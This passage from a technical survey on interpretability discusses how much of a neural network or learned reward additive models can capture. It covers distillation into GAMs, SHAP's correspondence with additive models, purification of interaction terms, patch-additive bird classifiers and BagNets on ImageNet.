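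Looking at many drops helps somewhat. Red blocks get +1/3 in half the drops and −1/3 in the other half. For an additive function of independent features, a feature's share depends only on its own value, so this spread suggests that colour interacts with something, but doesn't identify what.

How natural such a reward is depends on the data. If a red block, the left bin and a lit lamp each occur 90% of the time, still independently, orders one and two hold about 94% of the variance of the same product. In records from a robot that already sorts well, the bin would depend on the block and the lamp, so the three signs would not be independent and the variance would no longer divide cleanly into shares.

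### Estimating the order of a fitted function

The shares for a learned function have to be estimated, and the estimates need care even for ordinary tabular data. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) fitted a model in which each interaction order has its own adjustable weight. On a heart disease dataset, the model put 77.6% of the variance at order one, which would suit a GAM. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, it put 96.4% at order six. Yet a model restricted to order one did at least as well on the diabetes data, with an error rate of 22.4% against 23.1% for the model with all orders.

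A likely explanation is that the method does not force each interaction to average to zero over its own features, so a sixth-order term can include effects that single-feature curves could have represented. The high figure would then partly reflect how the function was split into terms, rather than how many features it had to combine.

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, applied a different measure to images. They estimated a function's mean order, which is the average number of features in its terms, weighted by each term's variance. This can be done without computing the individual terms, by replacing one pixel at a time with a fresh random value and recording half the average squared change in the output. The sum of these figures over all pixels counts each term's variance once for every pixel in the term, so dividing the sum by the total variance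 gives the mean order. A 784-pixel image requires 784 estimates, although the function has more than 10²³⁶ possible terms.

Their test case was a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. The network computes a score for each of the ten digits, then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The scores had mean orders between 1.35 and 1.92. Hoyt and Owen show that if the mean order is 1 + ε, single-feature terms explain at least 1 − ε of the variance. By a similar argument, a GA2M with every pair explains at least (3 − mean order)/2 of the variance. For the digit scores, these bounds guarantee that a GAM explains at least 8% to 65% of the variance, depending on the digit, and a GA2M at least 54% to 82%. However, the GA2M would have 306,936 heatmaps, one for each pair of pixels.

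These figures are probably too optimistic for real digits. The functional ANOVA needs independent inputs, so Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel separately, usually from the values it takes in real images of a given digit. Pictures made this way lose the dependence between neighbouring pixels that makes up a pen stroke, and the network may well use larger groups of pixels when there are strokes to recognise.

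After softmax, the mean orders of the same network were mostly between 3 and 20, and they varied much more with how the pixels were sampled. For the digit 1, two estimates exceeded the maximum possible value of 784 because that output had almost no variance to divide by. A mean order above 3 does not guarantee that a GA2M can capture any of the variance.

### Order depends on the representation

The jump after softmax supports an objection to the constructed examples, that interaction order does not depend on the goal alone. Exponentiating turns a sum into a product, and taking the logarithm turns the product back into a sum. Lengerich and colleagues note that x₁x₂ loses its interaction when we take its logarithm, so a GAM with a logarithmic link can represent it when both features are positive.

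With a logit link, one-pixel terms can reproduce even the ten-pixel detector almost exactly. Subtracting 9.5 from the number of pixels that are on and multiplying by 20 gives log-odds for which the probability is almost exactly 1 when all ten are on and almost exactly 0 otherwise. These log-odds are a sum of ten linear terms, one per pixel. The 5.4% ceiling applies only to terms added on the scale of the detector itself. A logarithm would not work as the link, because the detector is often zero.

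No such transformation works for the sorting robot. The reward has an average product of zero with every one- or two-feature term, and therefore with any sum of those terms. If a sum were positive after every correct drop and negative after every wrong one, its product with the reward would always be positive, so the average could not be zero. The same argument rules out a sum of pair terms that separates right-pointing chevrons from left-pointing ones.

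Changing the scale also causes a problem for rewards that it doesn't cause for classifiers. A classifier only has to rank the right label first, and taking logarithms preserves that ranking. But an agent adds up its rewards over time, and taking logarithms can change which total is larger. For example, rewards of 1 and 9 add up to more than rewards of 4 and 4, but their logarithms add up to less. A person can still use curves fitted to the logarithm of a reward if they convert the results back to rewards before adding them up.

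The choice of input features matters at least as much. If "agent at goal" is a feature, the grid reward needs a single term of order one, and the version with a door needs one heatmap. Changing how the picture is rendered can also remove the interaction, even though the task stays the same. Suppose each cell has one grey pixel instead of a red and a green one, with its own shade for a cell that contains both agent and goal. Then one curve per pixel, with a spike at that shade, represents the reward exactly.

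This reply could be made for any objective, because any objective has order one if one of the features is the objective itself. Such a model explains nothing. A low order is useful only if people can also check how the system computes each feature. "Agent at goal" easily meets this condition in a gridworld, where two pixels determine it. In a photograph, a large network might compute the same feature, and the interactions would remain inside that network.

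## Copying a network into an additive model: what fidelity costs and what people can use

A trained network has no short formula from which to calculate how much of it an additive model could capture. Instead, one can train an additive model (the student) to imitate the network (the teacher), which is called distillation, and measure how much their outputs differ. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) applied distillation to networks trained on five data sets. All five were tables with 10 to 46 columns, and none contained images.

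The main teacher was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units. If F(x) is its output for a record x, the student's curves are the ones that minimise the average of

[F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − … − hₚ(xₚ)]²

over the training records. The true labels play no part in this, and neither do the network's internal workings, so the same procedure would work on a network that reads images.

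The student never sees the labels, so its curves should describe the network, including the network's mistakes. Tan and colleagues checked this with an invented function that was exactly additive. A GAM trained directly on the function had a typical error of 0.02, and the network had one of 0.14. A GAM trained to copy the network had an error of 0.12 on the true function. Since a GAM could have represented that function almost perfectly, most of this error must have come from the network. This behaviour is useful for checking a learned reward, because the aim is to find faults in the fitted function.

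### How each method shares out an interaction

Other methods can produce curves from a network. A partial dependence curve plots the network's average output when a feature is set to each value in turn across all records. A SHAP curve averages the feature's SHAP values over all records with the same value of the feature. A gradient curve does the same with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value.

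Every method has to put some of each interaction into the curves and lose the rest. Tan and colleagues compare the results with each feature's main effect and total effect. The main effect includes only the terms that depend on that feature alone. The total effect also includes every interaction the feature takes part in, averaged over the other features, so two interacting features are each credited with the whole interaction.

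In the earlier example, a robot's reward is a × b, where a = 1 if it cleans the table and b = 1 if it breaks nothing. Suppose each happens in 70% of runs. The accompanying table shows how much the curve for a rises between a = 0 and a = 1, first if the two outcomes are independent and then if they occur together in 60% of runs. The last column gives the typical error of the summed curves in the second case.

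| Method | Rise, independent | Rise, correlated | Error, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0 | 0 | – |
| Distilled student | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| SHAP, averaged | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Total effect, averaged over runs with the same a | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

With independent features, every method except the main effect gives the same curve. With correlated features, the other methods all differ from the student, which has the smallest error because it is trained to minimise that error. The gradient method credits the whole product to each feature, so it predicts 1.71 for a run that earned 1.

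Some interactions vanish completely from the curves, such as the product of two independent features with mean zero. Tan and colleagues included such a product, x₁x₂, in another invented function with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and it had no visible effect on any method's curves. The function's |x₃|^(2|x₄|) term was visible because it adds 1/(2|x₄| + 1) to the total effect of x₄, which raises the curve from 1 to 2 at x₄ = 0.

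### Fidelity on five tables

*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) reports how far each set of curves was from the network's outputs. Lower values mean a closer match, and the scale differs between rows.

| Data | Distilled student | Partial dependence | SHAP, averaged | Gradient, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
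| Loan risk | 1.74 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Telescope signals | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Credit risk | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The student came closest to the network every time, but its error varied widely. The last three rows are in log-odds, where an error of 0.15 changes the odds by about 16% and an error of 1.78 changes them by a factor of about six. On bike rentals, the network's error against the real numbers was 0.38, much smaller than the student's error against the network.

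For bike rentals, Tan and colleagues found that adding up each record's own SHAP shares gave an error of 0.37 against the real rentals, about the same as the network's. Averaging the shares into curves raised the error to 1.02. A curve gives the same contribution to every record with the same feature value, whereas SHAP shares can differ between those records.

Tan and colleagues conclude that explanations with interactions tend to be more accurate than additive ones. Their results support this better for pair terms than for decision trees. Measured against the real outcomes, a distilled tree did clearly better than the additive student on bike rentals (an error of 0.60 against 0.98) and slightly better on telescope signals, but worse on the other three data sets. A student with added pair terms matched the tree on bike rentals and reduced the error on loans from 2.35 to 2.13, but scored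 almost the same as the plain additive student on the remaining three.

### What fifty people could do with the explanations

Tan and colleagues then tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 50 participants, all either doctoral students in technical subjects or college-educated people who had taken a machine learning course. Each participant saw one explanation of the bike-rental network and answered six questions about it. Among other things, they had to rank the features by importance, describe how demand depends on the hour, work out how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20, and find an error in the data.

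The first 24 participants saw either five curves or a tree with four levels of questions, built on the same five features.

| Result | Five curves | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Worked out the temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 |

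The curves did better in every row, but with about 12 people in each group, some of the gaps are tiny. The temperature result is probably four people against three. The order reversed on the temperature task when another 14 participants saw smaller explanations with two features. Everyone with the small tree answered correctly, compared with 14% of those with curves, perhaps because a tree shows its predictions as numbers, while people have to read a curve's values off an axis.

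Among explanations small enough to read, the additive one was both easier to use and slightly more accurate. Its five curves had an error of 1.07, while the tree that people saw had an error of 1.16. Even a tree with 64 leaves, which was hard to read at any size, only reached 1.0, so the tree that scored 0.60 must have been larger. The study therefore doesn't show that people do better with a less accurate explanation.

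Reading an explanation correctly is also different from understanding the network. Tan and colleagues took the correct ranking of the features from the explanations themselves. The rush-hour peaks that participants found in the hour curve occur only on working days. When the researchers added a pair term for hour and working day, it showed that weekend demand was low at both commuting times and peaked around midday, so someone who read the hour curve correctly would still have been wrong about weekends.

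An average curve can still reveal a real fault in the network. In the credit data, lenders expected the output to fall as the time since a customer's most recent account increased, but the student's curve rose. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in every record. The network's output rose for 70% of them, which confirmed the fault, though the curve described the network poorly for the other 30%.

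### What a reader loses with higher orders

In a GAM, one curve shows a feature's whole effect, whatever values the other features take. This is no longer true for a feature that appears in pair terms. In the GA2M for bike rentals in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heatmaps, so a reader has to combine eight plots to understand it. A prediction also no longer splits into one contribution per feature, because each heatmap depends on two features.

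A term of three features can't be drawn on a single flat plot. If each feature has ten levels, a pair fills one heatmap of 100 cells, a triple needs ten such heatmaps, and a group of four needs 100. Enouen and Liu, who train additive models as a check on Shapley explanations, still count models with pairs as interpretable, but note that it isn't obvious when to stop adding higher-order terms. Single-feature curves also vary in how easy they are to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) had 57 participants judge 144 plots and found that the number of kinks in a curve predicted how demanding the plot felt.

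The 2026 paper with the bike GA2M offers a partial solution by drawing several curves for a feature and stating when each applies. For example, the hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off. With up to two conditions per curve, the model can represent some three-way interactions using only curves. On bike rentals, a version with one condition closed 83% of the accuracy gap between a GAM and a GA2M. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps. However, the method relies on conditions that mean something to the reader, such as "on working days". A condition on a single pixel, such as "when pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.3", usually would not.

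Interactions also make it harder to compute guarantees about a model. One example is finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a classification, whatever values the others take within a given range. In a GAM, which sums single-feature terms, one can calculate separately how far each feature could push the score towards another class, then let the features with the least effect vary first. With interactions, a feature's effect depends on which others can vary. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is then as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network, even if the interaction order is bounded. The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas for a GAM it grows in proportion. The theorem doesn't specify the bound, so it doesn't establish that pairwise interactions alone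 make the problem this hard. Refaeli and colleagues also give workable algorithms for models whose interacting groups overlap little, but groups of neighbouring pixels probably overlap too much.

### One function, several sets of curves

The invented figures below are for bike rentals, in hundreds, at two times of day. They show how much the curves can differ when no rule determines what goes in the curves and what goes in the heatmaps.

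| | Working day | Day off |
|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 9 | 1 |
| Midday | 3 | 7 |

A GA2M can represent these four numbers in infinitely many ways. Each row of the next table is a complete model, and all four models make identical predictions. The heatmap column lists the rush-hour values and then the midday values, with the working day first in each pair.

| Model | Constant | Curve for time: rush hour, midday | Curve for day: working, off | Heatmap |
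|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1; 3, 7 |
| B | 0 | −4, +4 | 0, 0 | 13, 5; −1, 3 |
| C | 5 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +3, −3; −3, +3 |
| D | 5.6 | +1.8, −1.8 | +0.4, −1.6 | +1.2, −4.8; −1.2, +4.8 |

Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude from B that rush hour reduces demand and from D that it increases demand. Training can produce either B or D, because nothing in the predictions favours one over the other.

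Purification removes this freedom by moving as much as possible into the simplest terms. The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues starts with the heatmap. In A, both rows average 5, so it subtracts 5 from every cell and adds it to the curve for time. That leaves 4 and −4 in the first row, and −2 and 2 in the second. The columns now average 1 and −1, which it moves to the curve for the day. The curve for time is 5 at both points, so the algorithm moves its average, 5, into the constant. The result is model C, which the algorithm also produces from B. When the features are correlated, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm repeats these steps, and the amount left to move at least halves each time.

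Model C weights all four cells equally. If 80% of the days are working days, the same steps with weighted averages give model D, whose curve for time has a rush-hour peak that C lacks. Both models are correctly purified, but for different data distributions. An agent acting on a learned reward may change the distribution, and the reward's purified curves may then change too.

Tan and colleagues note that in a model trained on intensive care records, purification substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions. In *pureGAM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) build the condition into training instead of applying it afterwards. They prove that this does not reduce accuracy and that, under a mild assumption about the data, it leaves only one best-fitting model for any chosen maximum order.

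Uniqueness in theory helps less when features are strongly correlated. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals in all records with temperatures between 15 and 18, and retrained the network. They didn't change the "feels like" temperature, but its correlation with the real temperature is 0.988, and a bump appeared in the student's curves for both. The experiment can't show whether the network used both features or the student split the effect between them.

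Zhang and colleagues give an example with a known correct answer, in which the outcome depends directly on three features, one of them almost exactly the square of a fourth. A neural additive model given the three correct features had an error of 0.528. Replacing that feature with the fourth gave 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. In another example, they tried a published remedy that penalizes correlation between the curves. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, and it remained unclear what each feature contributed. They suggest showing experts several models that predict about equally well and having them choose using their knowledge of the subject.

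*SAILS* (2026) reports simulations in which models with similar performance learned distinctly different interactions from the same data. An additive model that faithfully copies one network may therefore poorly describe another that performs just as well.

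## Bird photographs: accuracy lost when a network is made additive over patches

Tan and colleagues distilled only networks that worked on tabular data. In a related experiment on bird photographs, Enouen and Liu changed an image classifier so that it could only add up evidence from small regions of the picture, and measured how much accuracy it lost.

### How to make an image network additive

They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Each layer combines information from nearby positions, so after enough layers any part of the picture can affect how the network treats any other part. Enouen and Liu divided the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blocked most of this exchange. In the strictest version no patch affects the processing of another, and the score for a species is

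score = constant + f₁(patch 1) + f₂(patch 2) + … + f_d(patch d),

where d is the number of patches. In the looser versions, each term depends on a block of 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 neighbouring patches. The predicted species is the one with the highest score.

These terms are far more flexible than the curves of an ordinary GAM. A patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, and the network can combine those 768 numbers in any way. The strictest version therefore has order one in patches, but its order in pixels could be as high as 256. Such a term can't be drawn as a curve, but a map can show how much each patch of a particular photograph adds to the score. A GAM with one curve per pixel is a special case of a sum over patches, so the best such GAM could do no better than the best sum over patches.

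The photographs came from CUB, a standard collection covering 200 bird species. Enouen and Liu describe it as having over 6,000 labelled images, which is only about 30 per species. They also grouped the species into 37 families to create an easier task. They started all the networks from mostly pretrained weights, then trained them for 300 passes through the bird photographs.

During training they also hid random patches, because SHAP depends on what a model would predict from any subset of its inputs, and a network that has only seen complete photographs may give unreliable predictions when patches are missing. The full network whose accuracy is reported below was trained this way, and it might have been more accurate with ordinary training.

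| Model | Correct species | Correct family |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Sum over 3 by 3 blocks | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| Sum over 2 by 2 blocks | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |

Single patches carry a lot of information, since the sum over them gave the correct species a third of the time, compared with 0.5% for picking one of 200 species at random. When Enouen and Liu mapped the evidence for one species against a similar one, some of the models seemed to use clues that a birdwatcher would recognise, such as the orange beak and black mask that distinguish a cardinal from a summer tanager. But adding up such clues gave only about half the full network's accuracy on species.

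Letting neighbouring patches interact recovered 12.6 percentage points of accuracy on both tasks. Enlarging the blocks from four patches to nine added only 1.0 point for species and 0.5 for families. Enouen and Liu conclude that matching the full network requires interactions over longer distances, among more patches, or both. They acknowledge that a different additive architecture might also narrow the gap.

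The blocks leave out most possible interactions between patches, including most pairs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would have 196 patches and 19,110 pairs of patches. Only 702 pairs, about 4%, fit inside a 2 by 2 block, and 1,950, about 10%, fit inside a 3 by 3 block. If two species differ in which beak colour goes with which foot colour, a sum over blocks can't use that combination unless the beak and feet are within 48 pixels of each other, but a model with a term for every pair of patches could. So 46.8% isn't an upper limit for models with pair terms, and the small gain from larger blocks doesn't show whether the missing interactions involve distant pairs or large groups.

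### Two tables where selected interactions closed the gap

Enouen and Liu ran the same kind of comparison on two tabular datasets. One records hourly bike rentals with 13 features. The other describes plots of forest with 11 features, and the task is to predict which of seven kinds of tree grows there.

| Data | Measure | Unrestricted network | GAM | Additive model with selected interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
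| Bike rentals | Error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover | Accuracy (higher is better) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |

The bike figures are normalised squared errors, although the paper labels them R², which normally means the share of variance a model explains. The GAM's 17.4% is therefore the worst result in its row.

With interactions, the additive models slightly outperformed the unrestricted networks on both tables. However, they were too high-order to plot fully as curves and heatmaps. The bike model used 20 of the 377 possible groups of up to three features (from 13), and the tree model used 50 of the 1,023 possible groups of up to five (from 11).

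The researchers also chose the interactions differently for the tables and the bird photographs. For the tables, they trained a network and used it to find which features interacted, but for the photographs they fixed the groups of patches in advance by position. A similar search over 196 patches would have had to cover about 1.2 million groups of three. Some of the contrast between the tables and the photographs may therefore come from this difference in method.

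### Why SHAP and additive models rise and fall together

Enouen and Liu see the bird results as a warning about SHAP as well as GAMs. Their argument builds on the correspondence noted earlier between SHAP values and the curves of a GAM. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) describe this correspondence in detail in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*.

Suppose the model is f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), and each hidden feature is replaced with a random value from the data. A visible feature j then contributes fⱼ(xⱼ) to the expected output, and a hidden one contributes the average of fⱼ. Revealing feature i therefore changes the expected output by fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ. This change doesn't depend on which other features are already visible, so it equals the SHAP value of feature i, which is the average change over all orders of revealing the features.

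The argument depends on how one fills in the hidden features. If their values are drawn without regard to the visible ones, which is called interventional SHAP, the result holds however strongly the features are correlated. Observational SHAP instead averages over the values that usually go with the visible ones, and then the result needs independent features. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with the function x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean zero, variance one and correlation ρ. The observational share of x₁ is

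(1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂.

With ρ = 0.8, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the observational shares are 2.4 and 0.6, whereas interventional SHAP gives 2 and 1. Each observational share depends on both features even though the function has no interaction.

Bordt and von Luxburg also define n-Shapley values, which give shares to groups of up to n features. These are ordinary SHAP values when n = 1. When n equals the number of features, every interaction has its own entry, so none has to be divided among smaller groups. If the model has no interactions among more than n features, n-Shapley values recover its terms under the same conditions as before. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) relies on the case n = 2, which covers GA2Ms.

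When the model does have larger interactions, their effects are attributed to the smaller groups. For example, the reward for the sorting robot from earlier is the product of three signs, so the +1 for a correct drop comes entirely from a three-way interaction. The table shows how that +1 is divided.

| Largest group with its own share | Each single feature | Each pair | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
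| 1 | +1/3 | – | – |
| 2 | −1/6 | +1/2 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each row adds up to 1. Someone looking only at the single features would think the block's colour raised the reward in the first row, lowered it in the second and had no effect in the third.

Faith-SHAP, another extension, gives the same numbers here. It effectively fits a small additive model to a single prediction, choosing shares for groups of up to k features so that, for any set of visible features, the shares of the groups inside the set add up as closely as possible to the model's output. The two extensions differ for a four-way interaction worth +1. With groups of up to two features, n-Shapley values give each pair 1/3 and each single feature −1/4, while Faith-SHAP gives 3/10 and −1/5.

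Computing n-Shapley values directly for a photograph is infeasible. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate the model on every subset of its features, and there are 1,024 subsets for ten features but about 10⁵⁹ for 196 patches. Estimating the values is difficult even with ten features. Using up to a million samples, they could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely.

Enouen and Liu extend the correspondence to correlated inputs, using the observational version of SHAP. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly correlated, and filling a hidden patch with a random piece of another photograph would produce a picture unlike any real one. Their training method, InstaSHAP, fits an additive model by minimising the average of

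[f(x; S) − Σ φ_T(x_T)]²,

where S is a random set of visible features, f(x; S) is the expected output given only those features, and the sum covers only the groups T that lie entirely within S. A single-feature term therefore has to predict well when everything else is hidden, and a pair term supplies only what the two features add together. This purifies the terms during training. To get the SHAP values of a prediction, one then divides each term equally among its features, with no further sampling.

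Hiding features in this way did not make additive models less accurate on two tabular datasets. Averaged over five training runs, GAM accuracy was 91.3% with InstaSHAP and 91.1% without it on hospital records, and 84.3% with it and 84.2% without it on census incomes. The GAMs' curves also varied less between runs with InstaSHAP. These results suggest that hiding patches did not cause the additive bird models' much lower accuracy, but the evidence is weak because photographs may behave differently from tables.

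### Synergy and redundancy

When features are correlated, an interaction term in the observational decomposition can arise for two reasons. The features may have a joint effect that neither has alone, which Enouen and Liu call synergy, or they may carry overlapping information, which Enouen and Liu call redundancy.

The function x₁ + x₂ is a case of pure redundancy. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, each tells you something about the other, so the best prediction is 1.8x₁ from x₁ alone and 1.8x₂ from x₂ alone. Adding these predictions counts the overlap twice, and the pair term, −0.8(x₁ + x₂), subtracts the excess. Enouen and Liu classify an interaction by the covariance between its term and the whole function, which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy.

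The sign of the covariance describes the net effect, so both effects can be present at once. For the function x + xy, with the same kind of correlated features, the covariance is 1 − 4ρ², which turns negative once the correlation passes 0.5. The function still contains the product xy, which no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce unless the correlation is perfect.

The bike data, in which hour and working day interact, are their example of synergy, and tree cover is their example of redundancy. Alpine soils occur at high altitudes and montane soils lower down, so soil and altitude partly give the same information about which trees grow there. SHAP values don't show which kind of interaction they include.

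Redundancy alone can't explain why the GAM did worse on tree cover. A GAM represents x₁ + x₂ exactly, no matter how correlated the features are, because its curves don't have to match the best prediction from each feature alone. If the eight-point gap to the unrestricted network isn't a failure of training, it must come from something a sum of curves can't represent. Likewise, in the bird photographs, two patches of the same wing may be highly redundant without reducing an additive model's accuracy.

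### Using a GAM to check SHAP

Enouen and Liu propose testing SHAP by training a GAM, either on the same data as the network or to copy the network. If the GAM easily matches the network, SHAP explanations of that network can generally be trusted. If it can't, they recommend either looking for a better additive model or accepting that SHAP is probably not a sufficient explanation. SHAP fails this test badly on the bird photographs.

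If the full network were a sum over patches, some sum over patches would reach 65.0%, but training might not find it. Failing the test is therefore evidence that the full network is not such a sum, but not proof. The pretrained weights are a particular concern, because if they came from a network whose patches could exchange information, such as a standard ResNet, they would suit the full network better than the restricted ones. With about 30 photographs per species, there was little data to make up the difference. This is less of a problem for patch models trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection.

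Enouen and Liu accept that their training method may be at fault, but argue that the conclusion stands because other ways of estimating SHAP values also involve training networks. This reply is not convincing, because difficulty in training an estimator is a reason to doubt its estimates but doesn't show whether the original classifier relies on interactions.

The comparison between the additive models is better evidence. The sums over single patches and over 2 by 2 blocks used similar architectures and training, and the model with larger blocks scored 12.6 points higher. Some of that gain may come from the grid. If a patch boundary cuts through a bird's eye, no single patch contains the whole eye, but a block of four may. This interaction between patches might disappear if the features were eyes and beaks. Other methods tested on bird photographs use parts or named properties instead of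 patches.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Enouen and Liu write that simplifying with SHAP loses "at least 20 percentage points of accuracy". They measured this loss on separately trained additive models, and accuracy doesn't measure how much of the network's function those models reproduced. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a western gull a score of 8.1 for that species and 8.0 for the California gull. An additive copy with an error of 0.1 on each score could choose the wrong gull, even if it reproduced nearly all the variation in the scores. With 200 species, many of them similar, small errors could reduce accuracy a lot.

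An additive model can also make large errors in a classifier's scores without losing accuracy. Suppose each of a classifier's 200 scores is a sum over patches plus a complicated function of the whole picture that is the same for every score. The shared function changes neither the ranking of the species nor the probabilities after softmax. An additive model could therefore match the classifier's predictions perfectly, even though the SHAP values of each score would include shares of a large interaction. A learned reward has only one score, so such a function would not cancel out, and an agent trained on the reward would respond to it. For a reward, it makes more sense to compare the additive copy's output directly with the original's. Enouen and Liu allow for this comparison when they suggest training the GAM to copy the network, but they report only accuracy for the birds.

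Bordt and von Luxburg found a real case in which comparing accuracy would have been misleading. They estimated how much several kinds of classifier relied on interactions on four small tabular datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record using the most similar records in the training data, tended to be less accurate than a GAM but had a very high degree of interaction. A GAM would pass the accuracy test against this classifier, even though SHAP would obscure most of what the classifier computes. High-order functions aren't always hard to explain, however, because one can explain this classifier's label by showing the similar records that decided it.

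Correlated features cause a further problem. A GAM matches x₁ + x₂ perfectly, yet when the two features are correlated, the function's observational SHAP values mix them. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that, with correlated features, observational SHAP does not recover the curves of some functions that a GAM can represent. A perfect match is therefore enough for interventional SHAP but not for observational SHAP, the version they prefer for photographs.

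Even with independent features, a single SHAP explanation may reveal very little about an additive model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if learning it narrows the possible models to a set less able to fit random labels. They cite the GAM check, and prove that SHAP can be uninformative even for GAMs if the curves are decision trees of unlimited depth. In a GAM, the SHAP value for age in a 43-year-old gives the height of the age curve at 43. If the curve may jump anywhere, its height at 44 can't be inferred from that value.

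This doesn't contradict Enouen and Liu's theorem, which assumes that one can see the shares for every possible change to a single feature. A SHAP map of one photograph shows only the shares for that photograph. Günther and colleagues study tabular data, but a term that a network computes from a patch could also change abruptly when the patch changes slightly.

### Testing the network itself for additivity

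A later method does not require comparison with a separately trained GAM. In the sorting-robot example, red blocks got different SHAP shares in different drops, which revealed an interaction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of spread in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. For example, they take all the records with a given age and check how much the interventional SHAP value for age varies among them.

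They also prove that if this leftover variance, averaged over the data, is at most ε for each of d features, then some additive model matches the network with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. That model's curves are the average SHAP values at each feature value. One can also apply the test to a small region of the data, which is useful because a network may be nearly additive among similar patients but not overall.

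In an example from Günther and colleagues, a model predicts heart disease. When they raised one patient's age and left everything else alone, the predicted risk fell, even though the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients. The SHAP values of other features can change with age too, and a plot for age alone doesn't show that. They suggest adding a band to such plots that shows the largest and smallest change in the prediction for any patient in the region. A wide band means the plot should not be read as the effect of age.

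Günther and colleagues developed this test for tables, and it would be hard to use on the bird photographs. With 196 patches, d² is 38,416, so guaranteeing a mean squared error of 0.01 would require a leftover variance below 0.0000003 for every patch. The true error could be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but one would have to measure it. In a table of patients, one can average the SHAP values of everyone aged 43, but almost no two photographs contain an identical patch. One would therefore have to train a model to predict the average SHAP value from a patch's pixels, and a poor result could again be due to the training. Interventional SHAP also fills hidden patches with pieces of other photographs, so the test would partly measure how the network responds to images unlike any real photograph.

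## ImageNet from small patches: how well a sum of local evidence can do

Enouen and Liu's bird classifier lost about half its accuracy when it could only add up evidence from single patches. The loss is far smaller on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The main evidence comes from BagNets, a family of patch-adding networks that Brendel and Bethge trained in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019).

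### One score per patch

Brendel and Bethge started from a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions. A 1 by 1 convolution treats each position separately, instead of mixing it with its eight neighbours as a 3 by 3 convolution does. They kept only enough 3 by 3 layers for each output to depend on a square of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Brendel explains in *bag of local features models*, the published code, that this is equivalent to splitting the image into patches, so users don't have to do that themselves.

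The network gives every patch a score for every class, and the score of the whole picture is the average:

score for class c = (1/N) × [g_c(patch 1) + g_c(patch 2) + … + g_c(patch N)].

The function g_c is the same for every patch, so a patch's position makes no difference. Because the patches overlap, a beak cut off by the edge of one patch will usually be whole in another. Softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities.

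Plotting the patch scores at their positions gives a heatmap for each class. Unlike a saliency map, the heatmap is part of the computation, because its average is exactly the score the network uses for that class.

### Accuracy, then and now

ImageNet results often use top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. The top-5 figures below and the top-1 figure for ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The other top-1 figures come from berenslab's *BagNets v2*, a retrained version of the BagNets.

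| Network | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 46.1% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 58.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 76.1% |

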